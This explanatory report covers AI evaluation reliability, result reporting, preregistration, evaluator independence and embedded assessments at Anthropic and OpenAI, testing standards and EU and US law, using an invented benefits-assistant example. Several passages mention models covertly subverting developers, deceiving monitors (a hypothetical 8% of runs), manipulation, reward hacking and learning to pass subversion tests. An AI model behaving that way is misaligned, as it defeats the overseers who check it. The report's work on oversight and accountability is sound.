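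- **Safety** is how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)² for each task, averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The measure is somewhat generous with only five runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but would average 0.2 because its share of successes in five runs varies by chance. (An early version of the paper had a mistake in this calculation, so auditors should use the current one.)

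The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and a corrected part of τ-bench. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with simulated technical failures, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

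Two benchmarks, each run with one set of agent software, are a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole field, and τ-bench contributes only 26 tasks. The overall reliability score also depends on how the researchers chose to weight its parts. They left safety out of the score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The evidence that accuracy and consistency can diverge is stronger than the evidence for any particular trend.

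Errors in the answer key affect these measures too. If an agent is confident in a right answer that the key marks wrong, it will look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing faulty τ-bench tasks improved nearly every agent's predictability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators always run each task several times and report how much the results vary. It adds that 90% accuracy may be enough for a tool whose work a person reviews, but not for one that acts alone. The benefits assistant would advise the public without such review.

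### What a report should contain

The table sets out what the company would have to add to its one-line report before a reader could make these checks.

| What the reader wants to check | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| The grading | The judge's model version, prompt and rubric; its sensitivity and specificity; how many right and wrong responses people marked |
| The correction | Whether the score is raw or corrected, by what method, and whose responses were in the calibration set |
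| The margin of error | Whether it applies to these questions or to similar ones; the number of runs; which questions share a template |
| The average | The result for each question on each run |
| The choice of results | Every run, including abandoned ones, and the plan that the company wrote beforehand |

Published results seldom come with this much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum response length, was missing. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for was available.

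They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is not adjusted for sample size. For 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

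These figures describe the records that the researchers could collect, largely from leaderboards and shared databases, and a setting missing there may appear in a technical report. Rabanser and colleagues also note that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, so in some cases there may be nothing to report. But a buyer who relied on the same public sources would face the same gaps.

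Companies can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. Publishing the best of 20 equally good runs adds about 1.2 points to the invented score. The company could also score the responses with several judges and publish only the most lenient judge's scores, or report pass@5 as accuracy. It could compare two versions of the assistant on 20 groups of users and mention only the group that improved. Even if the versions were equally good, there would be a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

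Preregistration makes this kind of selection visible. For the benefits test, the plan should specify the judge, the main measure, the number of runs, the rule for excluding questions and the method for calculating the margin. The company would file the plan with an outside body that records the date. The company could still change the plan or report something unexpected, as long as it said so. An auditor would then compare the plan with the logs and the published report.

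A company could still run the test in secret first and then register a plan it knows will succeed, so the auditor also needs the billing records. It could also register ten plans and publish one result, so the register should be public. None of the benchmark records Reuel and colleagues examined linked to a preregistration, but this may only mean that their database didn't collect such links.

Canada argues for openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network). It wants evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It expects more disclosure for systems that could do more harm.

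It accepts three reasons for withholding material: the test data contain dangerous information, the methods would help people misuse a model, or publication would lead to contamination. In these cases, evaluators should explain how they built and checked the test data, and perhaps provide invented examples. They can also vary the detail by reader, since a developer may need the full account of an attack on its model, while the public needs to know only that the attack worked.

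The contamination exception could justify withholding much of a test. According to the Canadian post, evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, and the right amount is still under debate. But none of the three reasons would normally justify withholding the number of runs, the judge's error rates or the margin of error, because these reveal nothing about the questions. The agency can insist on these figures even if the company keeps every question secret.

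With the advisers' marks and the 50 templates taken into account, an adequate summary of the invented test might read:

> The assistant gave an acceptable answer to about 88% of 500 benefits questions (95% interval 86% to 91%). For new questions of the same kinds, the interval is 82% to 94%. We made the questions from 50 templates and asked each question once. An LLM judge marked every response. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, benefits advisers marked all 40 responses that the judge failed and a random 160 of the 460 that it passed. We registered the plan before testing, and this was the only run.

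## What makes a checker independent

The invented summary above doesn't identify the "we" who registered the plan and ran the test once. If the benefits company wrote it, the advisers who marked the responses may be its own staff, and the agency has only the company's word that there was no earlier run. If an outside firm wrote it, the agency needs to know who chose that firm, who paid it, and whether the company could have blocked publication.

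### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from the engineering association IEEE, divides independence into three kinds. Checkers have *technical independence* if they use their own methods and tools, *managerial independence* if they decide what to examine, and *financial independence* if they control their own budget. A checker can have any of these without the others.

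Technical independence fails most easily when the developer supplies both the test items and the harness. Suppose an outside firm funds its own work and chooses what to examine, but uses the benefits company's 500 questions, answer key, software and LLM judge. A rerun would repeat the outdated answers and the lenient grading, and would show only that the company's tools give a stable result. Without rebuilding everything, the firm would probably catch most of the faults described so far if it audited the answer key, graded a sample of responses itself and wrote its own scoring code.

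Managerial independence fails when the developer sets the scope. The company could hire the firm to check only "questions about the published rules", which are the 400 simple ones. Using its own tools, the firm would correctly report a score of 96% without ever seeing the complex questions, on which the assistant does much worse. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. The point holds even though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work.

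Financial pressure can exist even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. Suppose the company pays the firm 40,000 for the check and has promised another 100,000 a year to monitor the assistant if the agency adopts it. A bad report would then cost the firm that yearly income. If the company pays for the check in stages, it can also stop paying once the firm finds the first faults, leaving the check unfinished.

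All three failures come from the arrangements around the test, and could happen to an honest checker. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues this point generally. Its framework covers who defines the tasks, metrics and scoring, who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to the model, and whether participants can publish, replicate and continue the evaluation. In one of its cases, Kenya gained access through a joint exercise to test AI agents, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether anyone would renew it. Evaluators in that position might be unable to repeat the test a year later, even if they owed nothing to any developer.

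### Competence and freedom to publish

A checker with all three kinds of independence may still be of no use to the agency if it lacks expertise. A university laboratory with its own grant and software would approve the outdated answers if nobody there knew that the rates had changed in April. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements.

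Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role without one. For the benefits test, that might mean a benefits adviser, a software engineer and a statistician. Auditing a company that trains its own models would take a large and expensive team. Many of the people with the right skills have worked at the companies they would examine, so strict rules about past employment make competent checkers harder to find.

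Freedom to publish matters because the agency isn't the checker's client. Suppose the firm finds that the assistant's true score is about 88%, but its contract allows publication only with the company's consent. The company could fix its judge and say nothing, and the agency would still have the 92% figure, unaware that a check had taken place. A public notice of each engagement before it starts, like the preregistration of a test, would at least make a missing report visible.

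### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has tried to turn such conditions into a standard. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the network issued AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", as a standard and checklist on 4 December 2025. Transluce, which founded and chairs the network, also evaluates models, so evaluators wrote the rules that others are to judge them by.

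Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds a gap in each of its clauses on control and conflicts of interest.

| Clause | Requirement | Gap, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, control | The system's developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor of the developer may have such control |
| 2.4, disclosure | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | No specific question about, for example, a sibling's shares or a donor's stake in the developer |
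| 2.4(3), ownership | The evaluator discloses any equity stake that a competitor holds in it | The stake is still allowed |
| 2.4(5), employment | The evaluator states whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

Two cases illustrate the last gap. During METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, and that question didn't require METR to mention the talks. METR did report them in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source. In the other case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

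Other fields closed these gaps long ago. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

Clause 2.4 is broad enough that a conscientious evaluator would disclose most of these ties anyway. But a reader of the completed checklist can't tell whether a "No" means there was nothing to disclose. The checklist could fix much of this by also asking whether any staff worked for the developer in the past four years, whether any are discussing a job there, and whether a competitor controls the evaluator. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. Extra questions wouldn't help with that, because an evaluator that wants another invitation has a reason to please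 the developer even if it discloses everything.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 the debate moved to evaluators who work inside the companies. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) so that others could verify any promise to slow down. These *embedded evaluators* would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, with "employee-level" access.

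Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts.
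2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company should embed more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
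4. **Protection from retaliation.** This covers lawsuits, and includes funding that continues after an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's senior risk staff see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to employees one to one.

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution"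 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

As Desai points out, the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the external assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. "Auditor or evaluator" also covers several of the jobs described earlier. One company could hire someone to run new tests and another could hire someone to review its paperwork, and neither assessor would have to check any test's answer key.

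Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company must also have an auditor a month before it must have standards to audit against. An auditor that helps write the standards during that month will later be judging its own work, which is one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

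### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Any other business Accenture does with Anthropic would be relevant to the letter's first condition.

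OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
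| Goodfire | Training runs, through analysis of the models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; no payment |

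Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call independent. It reports first to OpenAI, the company it assesses, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. As Bak-Coleman notes, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would still allow Goodfire to do the assessment. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire's findings may well help OpenAI make its models safer, but outsiders should not treat them as confirmation of OpenAI's claims.

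Transluce's pilot with OpenAI comes closest to a check of test data and test procedures, because its main subject is OpenAI's own tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also gives the pilot's terms in enough detail to compare them with the letter from the network that Transluce chairs.

The pilot does well on independence. Transluce accepts no payment and has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. Transluce can take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

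The pilot falls short on access. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI could, in principle, select its best tests for review. Transluce's main protection is its right to publish a list of its requests and the ones OpenAI declined.

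The publication terms are also weaker than those in the letter. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything Transluce learns inside the company. Transluce is also barred from publishing any results about internal-only models. If a test worked well on released models but missed deception in an unreleased one, the board committee would hear of it, but Transluce could not tell the public.

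Transluce calls the pilot a first step and intends to make a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. It may be reasonable to accept six weeks of limited access to get more later. But the chair of the network behind the letter agreed to less than the letter's minimum within two months of its publication.

The other agreements also limit access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and treats the right to publicly explain the work's conditions and limits as essential. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according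 to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

### The argument for embedding

The case for embedded evaluators rests on four premises:

1. Some of the facts that bear on risk exist only inside the company.
2. The company can't safely publish all of them.
3. The public shouldn't have to take the company's word for them.
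4. Outsiders can work inside the company, keep their judgement and report what they find.

If all four premises are true, companies should give outsiders access. The first is hard to dispute. In the benefits example, only the company's change history would reveal the 40 deleted questions, and a developer of advanced models has far more such records. Anthropic supports the second by pointing out that some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. On the third, Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, argued in a speech that evaluations can be biased when "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise.

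Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and a badge and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges argues that METR had this problem before it moved in. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

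Amodei defends embedding auditors by noting that banking supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is limited because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Gyges notes that Anthropic can withdraw any authority that METR has. Chiodo also gives a reason for embedding. He says that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that they need "access to people, primarily". But it is difficult for auditors to talk to staff for months without becoming familiar with them.

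An evaluator can reduce the risk of capture by dividing the work. Some of its staff work inside the company and collect the evidence, while colleagues who have never met the company's staff read the same logs and reach their own conclusions. If the evaluators inside the company are regularly more lenient, that suggests capture. This works only if the company lets the second group see the evidence, and a company that keeps everything on its own premises may refuse.

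Amodei's proposal let Anthropic redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes the same restriction from Apollo's terms with OpenAI. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter rather than a technical one.

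Chiodo's position would rule out nearly every check of a confidential system, and some details are dangerous to publish. Edwards has the better objection, because the same fact can be both confidential and embarrassing. Suppose evaluators find that an unreleased model deceived its monitors in 8% of runs. The company could ask them to remove the figure on the grounds that it is not public, and no reader could tell whether that was the real reason. It helps that evaluators can say redactions affected their conclusions, but METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a reader may still have to take on trust. A better rule would have someone outside the company read each disputed passage and decide whether to remove it.

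An evaluator may be lenient with a company that pays it. Transluce avoids this by refusing payment, and the letter's first condition would allow a fixed fee but not one that depends on the findings. Under either rule, an evaluator could still be lenient because it wants to be invited back.

A company could retaliate against an evaluator by suing it, cutting off its access halfway through or dropping it from the next round. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the two sides settle access rights before work begins, so that the developer is less able to restrict them once evaluators find something worrying. It also recommends that agreements include legal protection and a safe harbour, and warns that too much control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine their independence. This is a practical concern wherever evaluators write their notes on the company's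 devices. A contract can prevent lawsuits and loss of access, but it can't stop a company that chooses its own evaluators from dropping one from the next round.

Another doubt is whether there is anything definite to check. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught a model to do well on the tests for this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This gives evaluators something to test. For example, the first of the four claims in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that training did not incentivise subversion. But if Cotra is right about the methods, evaluators may often have to report that nobody can tell yet. Readers should treat that as a legitimate result and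 be wary of a programme in which it never occurs.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises the possibility that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than it protects people. The accord's undefined terms make this a real risk, because a company can say it has an independent auditor regardless of what the auditor is allowed to see.

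### Who should pay and who should choose

The developer usually pays for the check and chooses the checker. This is quick, and the cost falls on the company that profits from the product. But a company that can choose among several checkers can pick the most lenient one without paying anyone to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. This is an overstatement, since government institutes and academics also publish tests of leading models. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would handle funding, independence and accreditation (formal recognition that a checker is competent).

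A pooled fund would make each checker less dependent on any one company's money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. The Forum's members are the developers themselves, so they would still influence the fund unless somebody else decided how to spend it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) rightly treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems.

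The size of each contribution also matters. If six companies pay equal shares, the programme loses a sixth of its money when one leaves. If contributions are based on revenue and one company pays half, it could end the programme by leaving. Payments fixed for several years, or a levy that companies can't refuse, would remove that threat.

Charitable donations have paid for much of the field's work so far, but Tech Policy Press considers them too small and unpredictable to support it. Donors may also have interests of their own, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

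A government-funded checker does not depend on the developer for money, and a government, unlike a charity or fund, can pass a law that compels access. But governments have interests too. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and a checker funded by such an administration might hesitate to report that a leading American model is unsafe. On a smaller scale, the agency's managers may not want to hear that the benefits assistant scores 88% if a minister has already announced its launch date.

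Suppose the agency in the invented example has three candidates to check the company's test.

| | University laboratory | Testing firm | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | A research grant | The company | The agency |
| Own methods and tools | Yes | Yes | No; it helped to write the 500 questions |
| Chooses what to examine | Yes | No; the company sets the scope | Yes |
| Controls its budget | Yes | No | Yes |
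| Competence | No benefits expertise | Good | Good |
| Free to publish | Yes | Only if the company agrees | Yes |

The testing firm has three failures to the consultancy's one, but the firm's are easier to fix because they all come from its contract. The agency could hire the firm directly, pay a fixed fee in advance, let it examine any part of the test and guarantee its right to publish. No contract can fix the consultancy's failure, because the consultancy wrote the questions it would be checking and would probably overlook the same gaps again.

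The laboratory needs only two benefits advisers, and the agency could supply them if they had no part in buying the assistant. That makes the laboratory the cheapest choice, provided the grant doesn't come from a donor with shares in the company. If the agency is under pressure to launch, it should also ask its national audit office or another outside body to receive the report at the same time, so that the agency's managers can't delay or withhold it.

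## Standards for independent verification

The agency might try to shorten its contract with the university laboratory by asking for a check "to a recognised standard", but there are several, and they cover different things. Some set rules for the organisation that does the checking, and others give guidance on how to test. Laws determine which developers must accept an outside check. A checker could comply with most of these without comparing the company's answer key with the current benefit rates.

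### Bodies that check

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for bodies that carry out *conformity assessment*, which means showing whether something meets stated requirements. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, reviews how these standards might apply to AI. The table shows what some of the standards would mean for the invented assistant.

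| Standard | Who follows it | What it requires of a test | What the agency would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Validated methods, estimates of uncertainty and full records | A test report |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Competent inspectors, who use professional judgement where the requirements are general | An inspection report |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Evidence for a claim, but the standard excludes test results themselves | A statement that confirms a claim |
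| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Evaluation against a stated set of requirements | A certificate for the assistant |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems | Nothing specific; the auditors examine how the company manages its AI | A certificate for the company |

ISO and IEC have published all five, with ISO/IEC 42006 appearing in 2025. None of them deals specifically with tests of generative AI.

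ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to governing the test itself. A laboratory that develops its own method must validate it first. For the benefits test, that would include showing how well the LLM judge's verdicts match those of benefits advisers. If the customer supplies the sample, the laboratory's report must state that the results apply to the sample as received. The report must also identify any information the customer provided, and include a disclaimer if that information could affect the validity of the results. So if the company supplied its 500 questions and answer key, the report would have to say so, which would at least warn the agency that nobody had compared the questions with real enquiries.

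CEN-CENELEC identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard when third parties assess high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. The standard usefully bars the person who evaluated a product from deciding whether to certify it, and requires certifiers that do their own testing to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025. But a certificate shows only that a product meets specific requirements, and someone would first have to write those requirements for benefits advice.

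A certificate for an AI management system is easier to get and to misread. The company earns it by meeting ISO/IEC 42001, which covers matters such as policies, responsibilities and documented procedures, so it could hold a valid certificate even if its answer key contained 15 outdated rates.

In *accreditation*, a national body attests that a laboratory, inspector or certifier meets the relevant standard and any extra rules for its sector. Accreditation bodies themselves follow ISO/IEC 17011 and recognise one another's work through international agreements. Accreditation gives buyers outside evidence that an organisation is competent, but only in a specific activity. A laboratory accredited to test electrical safety, for example, is not accredited to grade benefits advice. Accreditation also doesn't confirm any individual result.

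The university laboratory probably has no accreditation for this kind of work, and getting it would take time and money. The agency could still write the ISO/IEC 17025 rules on methods and reporting into the contract, but it would then have to check for itself that the laboratory followed them.

### Guidance on testing

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI. From its title, part 3, "Verification and validation analysis of AI systems", looks like the document the laboratory needs. But ISO/IEC (2025), in the final draft, describes this analysis as something that "complements but does not involve testing". It consists of three other approaches:

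- *Formal methods* use mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property.
- *Simulation* tries out systems such as self-driving cars in conditions that would be impractical to create physically.
- *Evaluation* includes statistical analysis, benchmarking, and comparison of a model's confidence with its accuracy.

Only evaluation would be of much use for the benefits assistant. NIST notes in its 2025 outline for a testing standard that formal verification of large models is generally not achievable, and the assistant has no physical surroundings to simulate. The draft gives about seven pages to formal methods and one to evaluation, plus short annexes on benchmarking and related measures. It offers guidance rather than requirements and states that it does not specify a single approach for all AI systems.

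National standards bodies voted on the draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. An auditor who wants to cite part 3 should first check whether ISO and IEC have since published it, and whether the text has changed.

NIST's own testing standard is at an earlier stage. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed it as a draft outline, while its companion, on public documentation for models and datasets, had reached a full public draft that month. NIST calls the testing standard a *zero draft*, a proposal meant to give the formal standards process a head start. NIST plans to submit the finished draft to the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If the subcommittee takes it up, its members will develop it by consensus, and NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor.

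NIST does not intend the testing standard to prescribe methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. The outline is more definite about what evaluators should document. They should explain:

- what they could and could not measure
- how accurate, uncertain and generalisable the results are
- why they made their main choices, such as putting one objective before another
- how far the results will still apply as time passes and conditions change

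The company's report of "92% correct on 500 benefits questions" does none of this.

NIST also notes that evaluators can often make a measure more reliable by simplifying the concept behind it, but the simpler measure may be less informative about what they want to know. In the benefits test, two graders will agree more often on whether a response contains the right weekly rate than on whether it is good advice. A standard that rewarded agreement between graders could therefore lead evaluators to choose the narrower question.

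NIST AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework, helps an organisation design its own assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the framework's four stages, which the agency might use as follows.

| Stage | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | The agency decides that it needs to know whether claimants get advice they can safely act on |
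| Define and construct | It chooses what to measure, such as how often the assistant asks for a missing fact, and prepares the questions |
| Apply and measure | It runs the questions and also lets claimants try the assistant in two local offices |
| Synthesise and interrogate | It asks whether the two sets of results agree, and what they leave uncertain |

According to Marks, a consultant on technology risk, NIST recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing. NIST also warns that a measure may stop being a good one once it becomes a target. The framework is voluntary and does not list tests that every system must pass. Like AI 800-2, NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, it gives auditors good questions to ask but sets no pass mark for them to enforce. NIST took comments on the framework's initial public draft until 6 October 2026.

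### European law

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, when a *notified body* (an outside assessor designated by a government) examines a high-risk system's technical documentation, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data. If the assessor isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. An assessor with these powers could read all 500 questions, check the answer key and regrade the responses.

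Few systems will need an outside assessor. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits, providers assess themselves under a procedure called internal control. Outside assessment is mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need a third-party assessment under other safety laws. If the benefits assistant counted as high-risk, the company would have to meet the data requirements of Article 10 once they apply, but the Act would not require anyone outside the company to check the assistant's answer key.

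European standards will influence how companies assess themselves. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's official journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft of such a standard for quality management, covers verification and validation, data management and changes to a system. It was out for formal consultation in October 2025.

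The draft takes its definition of validation from the science of measurement: verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose". Its example is a method for measuring nitrogen in water, which scientists can also validate for human blood serum. A benefits test also needs new validation when its use changes. If the company had validated its 500 questions as a test for trained staff who look up rules, it would have to validate them again before using the score to predict how well the assistant serves the public.

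For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet this duty. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act in some other way. Its chapter on safety and security calls for three qualities in a test:

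- **Internal validity** means that the results are scientifically sound within the test itself. A wrong reference answer or a broken harness would undermine it.
- **External validity** means that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests, with exceptions, for instance if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if an early search for evaluators fails. These commitments cover only the large model underneath a product like the benefits assistant, not the company's instructions, search tool or 500 questions.

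### US law

No US federal law requires outside checks of AI models, but several states acted in 2026. Many of the new measures use the term *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for a body officially approved to assess AI systems.

Illinois has gone furthest. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed in July requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the Illinois act also covers auditors' access and the retention and publication of audit results.

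California has focused on the auditors. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop the standards and procedures, and AB 1405 bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. California may soon need such auditors itself, as it recently launched AskCA, an assistant that helps residents find government services. The governor's office says AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, but doesn't mention technical competence, which the SB 813 working groups may address.

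Two other states were still deciding. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a study, due on 1 November 2026, of whether and how to license IVOs. The Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version lacks it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). It will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027. The provision would require tests of the models themselves, whereas an audit can consist of checking whether a company follows its own published procedures.

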